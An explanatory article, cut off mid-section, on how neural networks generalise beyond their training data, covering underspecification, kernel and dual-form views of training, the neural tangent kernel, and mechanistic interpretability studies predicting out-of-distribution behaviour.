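# How neural networks generalise: explanations from the training distribution and explanations from the weights

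## What does it mean to explain how a network generalises?

Generalisation is how a trained neural network behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. Researchers explain this behaviour in two main ways. Some examine the network's weights, the numbers it learned during training, and the computations it performs with them. Others study the training data and work out how it shaped what the network learned.

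A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input such as an image or a sentence is represented as a list of numbers. The first layer combines that list with some of the weights, applies a simple nonlinear operation and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer, which does the same. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input.

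Training sets a network's weights automatically. A developer collects examples, each pairing an input with the correct output, and chooses a loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct one. The weights start at random values. Gradient descent then computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss on a batch of examples, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The step is w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the list of all weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight and η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step thousands or millions of times.

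The examples are a finite sample from a training distribution, the probability distribution that determines which inputs appear and how often. Developers usually hold back some of the sample and test the finished network on it. The held-out score is a good guide to performance on new inputs of the kind seen in training, called in-distribution inputs, because an average over a large sample is close to the average over the whole distribution. Inputs of a kind absent from training are called out-of-distribution (OOD). This reasoning doesn't apply to them, so predicting what the network will do with them requires some other basis.

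### The parentheses task

A small artificial task shows how wide that gap can be. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained networks to label strings of brackets True or False. The strings have an even length of at most 40. Two rules matter:

- **Equal-Count** labels a string True if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- **Nested** labels a string True if the counts are equal and, in addition, no point in the string has more closing than opening brackets before it, reading from the left.

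It helps to keep a running depth, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. Equal-Count requires only that the depth finish at zero. Nested also requires that it never drop below zero on the way. Here are three strings of four brackets:

| String | Running depth | Equal-Count | Nested | Does training include this kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | Yes, with the label True |
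| `((()` | 1, 2, 3, 2 | False | False | Yes, with the label False |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | No |

Every Nested string has equal counts, so the table covers every possible combination. Li and colleagues left out strings like `())(`, the only kind on which the rules disagree. Their training set has 200,000 distinct strings, half True under both rules and half False under both.

Six strings of four brackets have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and four of those six are in the wrong order. At length 40, 20 out of every 21 strings with equal numbers are in the wrong order. The training data therefore omit a very large number of strings on which the two rules give opposite answers.

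Suppose a network has learned to label the training strings perfectly. What will it do with `())(`? A held-out test cannot help, however large it is. Write P for the training distribution and ℓ for the loss on one example. The quantity that a held-out test estimates is the expected loss of a function f,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

R depends only on what f does with strings that P can produce. Equal-Count and Nested agree on all of those strings, so they have the same R and get the same score on every string in any test set drawn from P. A million test strings would distinguish them no better than a thousand. The networks that Li and colleagues trained all reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings, but they differed from one another in how they treated the omitted ones.

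The experimenters can fix this by testing on the omitted strings, because they know exactly which strings they left out. Nobody knows exactly what is missing from the training data of a language model trained on a large part of the internet.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (Alex D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a machine-learning pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The pipeline is the data, the network's design and the training procedure together. A single network always does something definite with `())(`, but an underspecified pipeline doesn't determine which network training will produce.

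*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes for a general audience experiments in which researchers ran the same pipeline many times and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. In one experiment, they trained fifty image classifiers this way. The classifiers were practically equivalent on the standard test images. On versions of those images with blur, pixelation and similar damage, accuracy on some tests varied between seeds by orders of magnitude more than on the standard images. Similarly, in a medical pipeline for detecting eye disease, the seed made more difference on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than the ordinary validation scores would have suggested.

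Starting from a large pretrained model has not solved the problem seen in those 2020 models, at least in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) took an existing speech language model with a two-billion-parameter decoder and trained it further on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, six times, with a different seed each time. All six runs began from identical weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the examples and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the six models' error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On a different collection of speech, they spanned 8.57 points. A developer who chose the model with the best held-out score would have chosen the one with the worst score on the other collection.

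In the parentheses task, more data from the same distribution cannot help, because permitted strings carry no information about `())(`, however many there are. The speech results are less clear, but they also suggest that more data of the same kind doesn't help. When Ginjala and colleagues went from 100 to 460 hours of the same clean kind of recording, the spread between seeds in how unequally the models served different groups of speakers grew by a factor of 1.37. Going to 960 hours with more varied recordings reduced the spread but did not eliminate it. Variety looks more useful than volume here, though their attempt to separate the two did not reach statistical significance.

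The effect of the random seed may also depend on model size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much language models' next-word predictions differ when only the seed differs. After an early phase of agreement, the predictions diverge. Late in training, those of larger models slowly converge again, while those of smaller models never do. This is some reason to expect less arbitrariness from larger models. But predictions converge faster and more reliably for frequent words than for rare ones, so disagreement persists where data are scarce, which is also where one would most like to know what the model will do.

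### From data to structure to behaviour

If two networks have the same design, training data and test score but behave differently on new inputs, the difference must be in their weights. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes how this difference arises as a chain of steps.

1. The training distribution determines the loss landscape. Picture every possible setting of the weights as a point on a map, with the loss as the height of the ground. A change in the data changes the heights.
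2. Gradient descent moves downhill across this landscape and stops somewhere low.
3. The weights at the stopping point contain internal structure, meaning the algorithms and representations that the network uses. A circuit, a group of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, is one example. In the parentheses task the structure might be a comparison of two totals, or a check on whether the depth ever falls below zero.
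4. That structure produces the network's output on every input, including inputs unlike any in training.

Underspecification means that the second step can have more than one outcome. The data do not favour Equal-Count or Nested, so the loss landscape has equally low regions where the weights implement each of them. Which region training reaches depends partly on the random seed and partly on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning procedure prefer one of several solutions that fit the data.

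The last step of the chain is trivial in one sense, because a network's weights and input together determine its output. The stronger claim is that differences in generalisation come from differences in internal algorithms that a person could find and describe. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues put this forward as a position but do not prove it. They expect the learned algorithms to look more like bundles of partial programs and rules of thumb than clean programs, and they concede that it may be impossible to understand them as deeply as safety requires.

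Networks that behave similarly can differ in their internal structure. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how language models handle words with several meanings, compared copies of a very small model, Pythia-14M, that differed only in their random starting weights. It reports that the copies acquired the skill along very similar paths, but that the attention heads responsible for it (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) were in different layers from copy to copy. An account of how one network performs a task may therefore not apply to another, even if the two differ only in their starting weights.

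### Where each approach enters

Reading the weights enters the chain at the third step. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. "Reading the weights" is shorthand, since the raw weights rarely show a pattern that a person can recognise, and much of the work consists of feeding the network chosen inputs and examining its activations. For the parentheses task, a researcher could feed in `()))`, a string allowed in training because its counts are unequal, and look for a component that detects where the depth is negative. Finding one would be a reason, based entirely on in-distribution inputs, to predict that the network follows Nested and will label the OOD string `())(` False.

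An explanation from the training distribution starts with what the data contain and omit, then traces how this affects learning. In the parentheses task, this approach shows why two outcomes are possible, which inspecting one finished network would not. Knowing which outcome to expect requires a further argument about inductive bias.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says that mechanistic interpretability aims to be the biology of deep learning and that a mathematical theory of the learning process should aspire to be its physics, with each supporting the other. The analogy fits reasonably well, as long as the physics is understood to cover the whole learning process and not just the data.

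### Two meanings of "dual"

Researchers also describe the relation between weights and data as a "duality", and they use the word for two different things.

The older meaning concerns two descriptions of one model. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) applies to modern networks a result that goes back to work by Aizerman and colleagues in 1964. The result concerns linear layers, which multiply their input by a table of weights. After training by gradient descent, a layer can be written as that table, called the primal form, or as its starting weights plus a record of every training input it received, each stored with the error signal it produced. In this second form, called the dual form, the layer compares a new input with every stored input and adds up the error signals, each weighted by how closely its input matches the new one. The two forms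 give identical outputs for every input, so the choice between them depends on the computing resources each requires and on what one hopes to see.

The newer meaning concerns a problem and its dual. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) take the goal of interpretability to be understanding how a network generalises from its training data by working out the network's internal structure. Their dual problem is to find training data that would produce a desired form of generalisation. They call the solution to this second problem patterning, and describe the pair as reading and writing internal structure. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues had listed "learning to read" and "learning to write" as research directions a year earlier.

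In the parentheses task, reading structure means finding out which rule a trained network follows, and writing structure means choosing the training data so that the network follows Nested. One could add `())(` to the training set with the label False, but that requires knowing where the rules disagree. A harder version allows only strings on which both rules agree. Wang and Murfet attempted this version, with some success.

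An exact duality in the older sense does not give us a duality in the newer sense. The record of training inputs and error signals shows how each example contributed to the trained layer. But if the examples were different, gradient descent would take a different path, which would change the error signals too, so we can't use the old record to work out what layer the new data would have produced.

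## When are the weights and the training data two forms of one answer?

Linear regression doesn't share this limitation with the record that Irie and colleagues describe. A researcher can compute its weights from the training examples' coefficients, and can recompute both exactly when the data change.

### Linear regression in two forms

Linear regression multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results, f(x) = w·x. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

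Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²,

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th training input and its target, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ > 0 sets the penalty on large weights. Let X be the table with one training input per row, y the list of targets and I the identity matrix. At the minimum the slope is zero, which gives

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

This is the primal solution. The same zero-slope condition also gives λw = Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))xᵢ, so the weights are a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient aᵢ = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/λ. That coefficient is the error remaining on the example, divided by λ. Putting w = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ into f(x) = w·x gives the dual form:

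f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢk(xᵢ, x), with k(xᵢ, x) = xᵢ·x and a = (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

The function k is a kernel, a measure of how similar two inputs are.

The two solutions agree because (XᵀX + λI)Xᵀ and Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI) both multiply out to XᵀXXᵀ + λXᵀ. Multiplying the two equal products by (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ on the left and (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹ on the right gives (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹. Applying both sides to y gives w = Xᵀa = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) uses this "push-through" identity to pass between a feature-by-feature matrix and a sample-by-sample one. In practice, one inverts the smaller of the two.

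### A worked example

Suppose there are two training examples, (1,0,0) with target 1 and (1,1,0) with target 3. An exact fit requires the first weight to be 1 and the first two to add up to 3, so the second is 2. The third weight can be anything. The smallest weights that fit are (1,2,0), and ridge regression converges to them as λ shrinks to zero.

For the dual form, the similarities among the training inputs are 1 (the first with itself), 1 (the first with the second) and 2 (the second with itself). The coefficients must therefore satisfy a₁ + a₂ = 1 and a₁ + 2a₂ = 3, so a = (−1, 2). As a check, adding the training inputs with these coefficients gives −1·(1,0,0) + 2·(1,1,0) = (1,2,0).

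Now predict at (2,1,5):

| Form | Calculation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1·2 + 2·1 + 0·5 | 4 |
| Examples | −1·2 + 2·3 | 4 |

We can see from the weights that the third feature has no effect, and from the coefficients that the first example contributes −2 and the second +6.

But the third feature was zero throughout training, so a model with weights (1, 2, c) fits the data perfectly for every c. At the new input it predicts 4 + 5c, which is 9 when c = 1 and −1 when c = −1. The data determine the answer 4 only if we also prefer small weights. Gradient descent from zero also reaches the small-weight solution, because every step adds multiples of the training inputs and so never changes the third weight. If the third weight starts at c, it stays at c, and we must add the starting model's contribution, 5c, to the sum over examples to get the full prediction.

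With the learning rule fixed, we can work out how a change to the data would affect the prediction without running gradient descent again. If the second target had been 5, the similarities would stay the same, the coefficients would become (−3, 4), and the prediction would become 6.

### The representer theorem

The same algebra works if we first replace x with a longer list of features φ(x), computed by a fixed function, and set k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). The list can be infinite, as long as k is easy to compute. The function k is called a kernel. It defines a space of functions, and each function f in that space has a size ‖f‖, which corresponds to the length of w.

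Suppose we choose f from this space to minimise

E(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) + g(‖f‖),

where E is any measure of error that depends only on the outputs at the training inputs, and g is strictly increasing. The representer theorem guarantees that every minimiser has the form f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢk(xᵢ, x), with fixed numbers aᵢ. *When is there a representer theorem?* traces the result to Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1970. They worked with squared error, and Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, extended it to other errors and penalties.

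The proof splits f into a part built from the functions k(xᵢ, ·) and a part orthogonal to all of them. The orthogonal part is zero at every training input, so it can't reduce the error, but it does increase ‖f‖, so a minimiser has no orthogonal part. In the worked example, the orthogonal part is the third weight, c.

### Very wide networks

A neural network isn't linear in its weights, but for a small movement away from its starting weights w₀ it nearly is:

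f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀).

Here ∇f(x; w₀) lists how much the output at x changes with each weight. If we treat that list as the features of x, this is linear regression again, with the kernel k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀)·∇f(x′; w₀). *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave this kernel its name. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if the same small change of weights would change the network's output on both.

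The approximation is only useful if the weights stay close to where they started. In a very wide network they can, because many tiny changes to the weights add up to a large change in the output. Jacot and colleagues proved that, if the weights are suitably scaled, the kernel converges to a fixed function as the width goes to infinity. That function depends on the depth, the nonlinearity and the spread of the starting weights, and it stays constant during training. In a test with four-layer networks, the kernel grew noticeably over 200 training steps when the network was 500 units wide, but barely changed when it was 10,000 units wide.

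For squared error, they also derived what such a network predicts once training has converged:

f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y₀].

K is the table of similarities among the training inputs, k(x) lists their similarities to the new input, f₀ is the untrained network and y₀ is its output on the training inputs. The first term is the calculation from the worked example, where K⁻¹y was (−1, 2). The bracketed term, which corresponds to 5c, is zero at every training input but generally not elsewhere. Its value depends on the random starting weights, so the random seed can still affect predictions on new inputs, even at infinite width.

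### Domingos's claim

Real networks have finite width, and their kernels change during training. Domingos (2020) argued in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that the equivalence still holds. A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, as in the dual form above.

The argument starts from gradient descent with infinitely small steps. By the chain rule, the output at x changes at the rate

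df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ L′ᵢ(t)K_t(x, xᵢ),

where L′ᵢ(t) is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on example i, and K_t is the tangent kernel at the weights reached at time t. Adding this up over training gives

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫L′ᵢ(t)K_t(x, xᵢ)dt.

The derivation is exact up to this point and assumes nothing about width. Domingos defined the path kernel as K_path(x, xᵢ) = ∫K_t(x, xᵢ)dt, the similarity of two inputs accumulated over training. Multiplying and dividing each term by K_path gives a sum in the familiar kernel form, Σᵢ aᵢK_path(xᵢ, x), plus the starting model.

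Each coefficient aᵢ now depends on x, because it is an average of −L′ᵢ(t) weighted by how similar xᵢ was to x at each moment. Domingos acknowledged this in a remark after the proof, but it matters more than that suggests, because the form excludes almost no functions if its coefficients can vary with x. For any function h, we can set a₁(x) = h(x)/k(x₁, x) wherever the denominator isn't zero, and set the other coefficients to zero. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) treats whether path-kernel models are a broader class than kernel machines as an open question.

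Another objection is that the path kernel depends on the entire training run. It is calculated from the weights at every moment of training, so nobody can compute it until the network has been trained. Different data would give a different path and hence a different kernel. This dependence on the data also weakens Domingos's conclusion that deep learning doesn't discover new representations and only selects from features fixed in advance, namely the gradients of a predefined function. The function is fixed in advance, but the weights at which training evaluates its gradients depend on the data.

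### Later exact versions

In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) removed the assumption of infinitely small steps and made the coefficients independent of the new input x. Within each training step, they hold the gradients of the training examples fixed, as gradient descent does, and average the gradient at x along the straight line between the old and new weights. The result is an exact sum of kernel machines, one per training step.

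These merge into a single kernel machine if the slope of the loss stays the same throughout training. Whether other conditions also allow this is an open problem. Bell and colleagues keep the slope constant for classifiers by treating log-probabilities as the network's output. The usual loss is minus the log-probability of the correct class, so its slope with respect to that log-probability is always −1. They also set the last layer's starting weights to zero, so the untrained network gives the same output for every input.

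On a small artificial task, their formula reproduced a network's outputs to machine precision. On images of handwritten digits, the match was poor when they approximated the average along each training step with one point and close when they used 200. The equivalence holds, but the method requires the saved weights from every training step and a kernel that treats a training example differently from an identical input given as a query. Because the coefficients are fixed, the kernel contains nearly everything the network learned.

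Practical training also uses random batches of examples and more elaborate update rules. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends Domingos's integral to four common optimisers, including Adam, the default for many large networks. The extended formula gives the average output over random batches, with an error that shrinks as the learning rate η does. The proof assumes smooth networks, which strictly excludes those using the popular ReLU nonlinearity. A follow-up, *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026), derives the next correction, which includes a term, proportional to η, that reweights each example's contribution by the curvature of the loss, and another that comes from the randomness of the batches.

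These formulas still describe a completed run, but we can learn something about new inputs from them. The gradient at a new input can have a component orthogonal to the gradients of all the training examples, and training cannot adjust the output along that component. The 5 in (2,1,5) is such a component. In small experiments, Guo and colleagues found that a measure of this component identified failures to extrapolate.

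### When the network learns its own features

Researchers call training "lazy" when the kernel stays fixed, and "rich" or "feature-learning" when it changes. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two models. Each has two weights and a single training example, with input 1 and target 1.

- The model (θ₁ + θ₂)x has gradient (x, x), so its kernel is 2xx′ whatever the weights are.
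- The model θ₁θ₂x has gradient (θ₂x, θ₁x), so its kernel is (θ₁² + θ₂²)xx′. If training starts at (½, ½) it ends at (1, 1), and the factor in front of xx′ rises from ½ to 2.

If the product model has a second input feature with its own pair of weights, and that feature is always zero in the training data, then only the first feature's factor grows. Over training, the kernel therefore becomes more sensitive to the feature that is useful for fitting the data.

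In the rich regime, the data affect f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢk(xᵢ, x) through both the coefficients aᵢ and the similarities k(xᵢ, x), so the easy "what if" calculation fails. Changing the second target from 3 to 5 would change the similarities as well, and finding the new ones generally means training again. Influence functions are meant to estimate the effect of such changes without retraining.

Most networks of practical interest seem to be in the rich regime. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that leading networks substantially outperform the fixed kernels of their untrained counterparts. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) offers a theory in which a model's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions its gradients make significant use of, can fall during training. This can't happen with a fixed kernel. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025)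 disputes the vocabulary, arguing that one can define meaningful features that evolve even in lazy training. That may be right, but the limiting kernel of Jacot and colleagues still doesn't depend on the data.

The link between gradient descent and ridge regression also depends on the lazy regime. In that regime, gradient descent with tiny steps ends at the solution closest to its starting weights w₀, and ridge regression with the penalty λ‖w − w₀‖² approaches the same solution as λ goes to zero. Whittle and colleagues prove that this fails when features change. However small the penalty, it moves the weights in directions that don't change the training outputs but can change outputs on other inputs. In the product model, it can move the weights along the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1, where every point computes the same function, but in a larger network such movement may change the function.

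Some of the equivalence can be recovered. In *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) showed that an infinitely wide network that learns features is, once training has finished, a kernel machine with coefficients that don't depend on x, provided that training includes weight decay, a steady pull of every weight towards zero. The reason resembles the ridge calculation. When the weights stop changing, the pull of the data balances the pull towards zero, and each coefficient is again an error signal divided by the strength of the weight decay. Without weight decay, traces of the starting weights persist and the result fails. They also tested a network 5,000 units wide, trained on 300 images from two classes. As the theory predicts, the final kernel reproduced the network's predictions only when training included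 weight decay.

The adapted kernels also had lower test loss than the lazy ones, except in a narrow range of small training set sizes, where learning features led to overfitting. But one can no longer write down k before seeing the data. Lauditi and colleagues have to solve for it numerically, and for the version that follows gradient descent this means simulating the training dynamics.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) suggests that it may be more natural to draw the distinction separately for each of a kernel's principal directions than for the whole model. If so, the fixed-kernel formula could be accurate for some of what a network has learned and badly wrong for the rest.

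## What can the weights tell us about behaviour on new inputs?

When a network learns its own features, formulas that express it in terms of its training examples usually require a record of the whole training run. Mechanistic interpretability starts from the finished network instead. Researchers look for the components that matter for some behaviour, propose an algorithm that those components carry out, and test the proposal by interfering with them. They usually do this by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero or some other uninformative value. If the algorithm depends on the component, ablating it should damage the behaviour.

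Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of activations for each position. At each position, an attention head gives that position and each earlier one a share of attention, with the shares adding up to one, and copies more information from positions with larger shares. MLP layers then process each position separately, using units called neurons. At the end, the network gives every possible next token a score, called a logit.

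### The induction circuit

Suppose a text mentions "Mira Tolland" and, a page later, "Mira" again. A language model will probably predict "Tolland" next, even if the name never occurred in its training data. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe the pair of attention heads responsible:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Tolland" now holds the information that "Mira" came just before.
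2. A head in a later layer, called the induction head, operates at the second "Mira". It attends to the position marked as following "Mira" and raises the logit of the token there, "Tolland".

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the circuit needs two layers because "Tolland" and the second "Mira" share no information until the first head has acted.

The same steps work for any pair of tokens, so knowing the circuit lets us predict what the model will do with names it has never seen. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which are unlike most ordinary text. They add that the circuit helps out of distribution only if patterns early in a text are a good guide to what comes later.

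They also ablated, or removed, the induction heads in small models, which greatly reduced in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a later test in which models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters had to predict artificial token sequences. With all induction heads ablated, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest did much worse than before. Ablating the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference.

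That control is important because a plausible explanation is easy to find. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note that several standard methods, including some causal analyses, can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

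### An algorithm for modular addition

The best-known complete algorithm recovered from a network comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

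The network soon fitted every training pair but did badly on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

The algorithm treats numbers as angles, like hours on a clock. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113.

1. The network converts the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
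2. It combines these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each candidate answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct.
4. It adds up these values over several frequencies to get the logit of c.

A single frequency would leave the correct answer barely ahead of some wrong ones. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Here are the scores for 100 + 20 if every frequency counts equally:

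| Frequencies | c = 7 (correct) | c = 8 | c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| All five | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Several kinds of evidence support this account. The weights and activations repeat at the expected frequencies, and the five cosine terms explain 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Replacing the logits with the fitted cosine formula lowered the loss on pairs not used in training from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

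The algorithm covers all 12,769 pairs, including the 70% left out of training. But the left-out pairs were chosen at random, so they are in-distribution, and an ordinary held-out test would have shown that the finished network handles them. The weights were more informative earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss with only the five frequencies present, and again with only those five removed. Both measures showed steady progress towards the general algorithm before test accuracy jumped. However, the researchers had to know the algorithm before they could define these measures.

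Other networks may solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes follow-up work in which changing the training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in a very different kind of network, which generates an image of the answer.

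### Predicting which rule a network follows

In the parentheses task, a held-out test cannot show whether a network has learned Equal-Count or Nested, so we can learn more by inspecting the network. Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule a network had learned from attention patterns on in-distribution strings alone.

They trained 270 transformers with one, two or three layers, varying the number of heads, the weight decay and the random seed. On the omitted strings, which have equal counts in the wrong order, 66 networks answered True every time, as Equal-Count requires. Only three answered False every time, as Nested requires, though 28 answered False on at least 90% of the strings. Another 18 followed a cruder, unintended rule, answering True if the string began with an opening bracket.

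Li and colleagues looked at attention from the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. They call a position a violation if the running depth there is below zero. A head counts as hierarchical if its attention cleanly separates violations from other positions in at least 80% of the strings that contain both. Nearly all such heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the violations. Sign-matching heads attend more to the violations if the string ends at a negative depth, and more to the other positions if it doesn't.

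| String | Running depth | In training? | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | Yes | Positions 3 and 4 | Positions 3 and 4 |
| `())(((` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2 | Yes | Position 3 | All except position 3 |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | No | Position 3 | All except position 3 |

The last row assumes that a head keeps its pattern on the omitted strings. This is often true, but a quarter of the sign-matching heads found on in-distribution strings switched to favouring violations on the omitted ones.

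Equal-Count does not depend on the position of a violation, so a hierarchical head suggests that a network has learned Nested. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head gave Nested's answer, False, on more than half of the omitted strings. The absence of a hierarchical head was less informative, since 32% of the networks that behaved this way had none. One-layer networks had no hierarchical heads and never learned Nested.

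The training settings might also predict which networks are Nested. Li and colleagues compared the two predictors using AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen Nested network above a randomly chosen non-Nested one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Predictor | Random held-out networks | Networks with unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head present | 0.85 | 0.73 |
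| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who has already trained many networks with the same settings has little reason to look inside a new one to predict its behaviour on new inputs. When the settings are unfamiliar, they lose almost all their predictive value, but the internal patterns keep much of theirs. The attention statistics predicted behaviour slightly better than the hierarchical heads did, without using the idea of a violation, so a person doesn't need to understand a pattern for it to predict well here.

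A second experiment used 79 larger transformers, with about 19 million parameters each, that turn English statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The first produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the second "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

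Li and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the main auxiliary just before the question begins, and found them in 59 of the 79 networks. Of these 59, 76% followed the main-clause rule on the new sentences, which is not far above the 67% or so that their figures imply for all 79 networks. The comparison with the 20 networks that lacked such a head is more useful, since only about 40% of those followed the rule. The AUROC was 0.76, so these heads help predict which rule a network will follow, but the prediction is far from certain.

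### When ablation and prediction disagree

If hierarchical heads implement Nested, ablating them should make a network less likely to follow it. Li and colleagues ablated all the heads at once by making each one attend equally to every position available to it. This weakened Nested behaviour on the omitted strings in networks with violation-detecting heads, as expected, but strengthened it in networks with sign-matching heads. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects. The sign-matching heads were therefore interfering with Nested, even though their presence predicted that a network would follow it.

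This reversal holds only for heads classified by their attention on the omitted strings. When Li and colleagues classified heads on in-distribution strings, as they did to make their predictions, ablating either type tended to weaken Nested behaviour. Some of the heads that change their attention pattern on the omitted strings presumably account for the difference. In the question task, ablating the predictive heads had almost no effect, in or out of distribution.

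Ablation results on familiar strings were also a poor guide to results on new ones. Making attention uniform reduced in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6% on average, but it drastically changed some networks' behaviour on the omitted strings. Across networks, the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits make up for the missing one on familiar inputs but become unreliable elsewhere. Whatever the reason, a researcher who dismisses a head as irrelevant because ablating it does no damage on in-distribution data could be badly wrong about new inputs.

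The 18 networks with the first-bracket rule present a similar problem. The rule would fail on half of the False strings in the training data, so these networks could not have been using it on that data. Li and colleagues think it comes from a circuit that was useful early in training and that the finished network suppresses only on familiar strings. A correct account of how these networks handle familiar strings could therefore still give the wrong prediction for `())(`.

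### Predicting a language model's errors

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about causal analysis. They worked mainly with one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to predict which of its answers would be wrong after they changed the prompt.

In one of their five tasks, the model must judge whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The proposed algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and outputs yes if both are true. To find where the model stores the result of the first check, they run the model on two prompts and copy part of the activations from one run into the other. They search for the part that, when copied, changes the model's answer to what the algorithm would output if the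 result of its first check were copied in the same way. This is a causal test because they change the activations and observe the effect on the answer.

Huang and colleagues then use that part to predict errors, a method they call counterfactual simulation. Suppose the model correctly says that $7 lies between $5 and $10. A new prompt gives prices in lira, and its item costs less than the lower bound. If we copy the stored comparison from the new prompt into the old run, the answer should change to no. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't make the comparison properly for the lira prompt, so its answer to that prompt is suspect. They repeat this with several old prompts.

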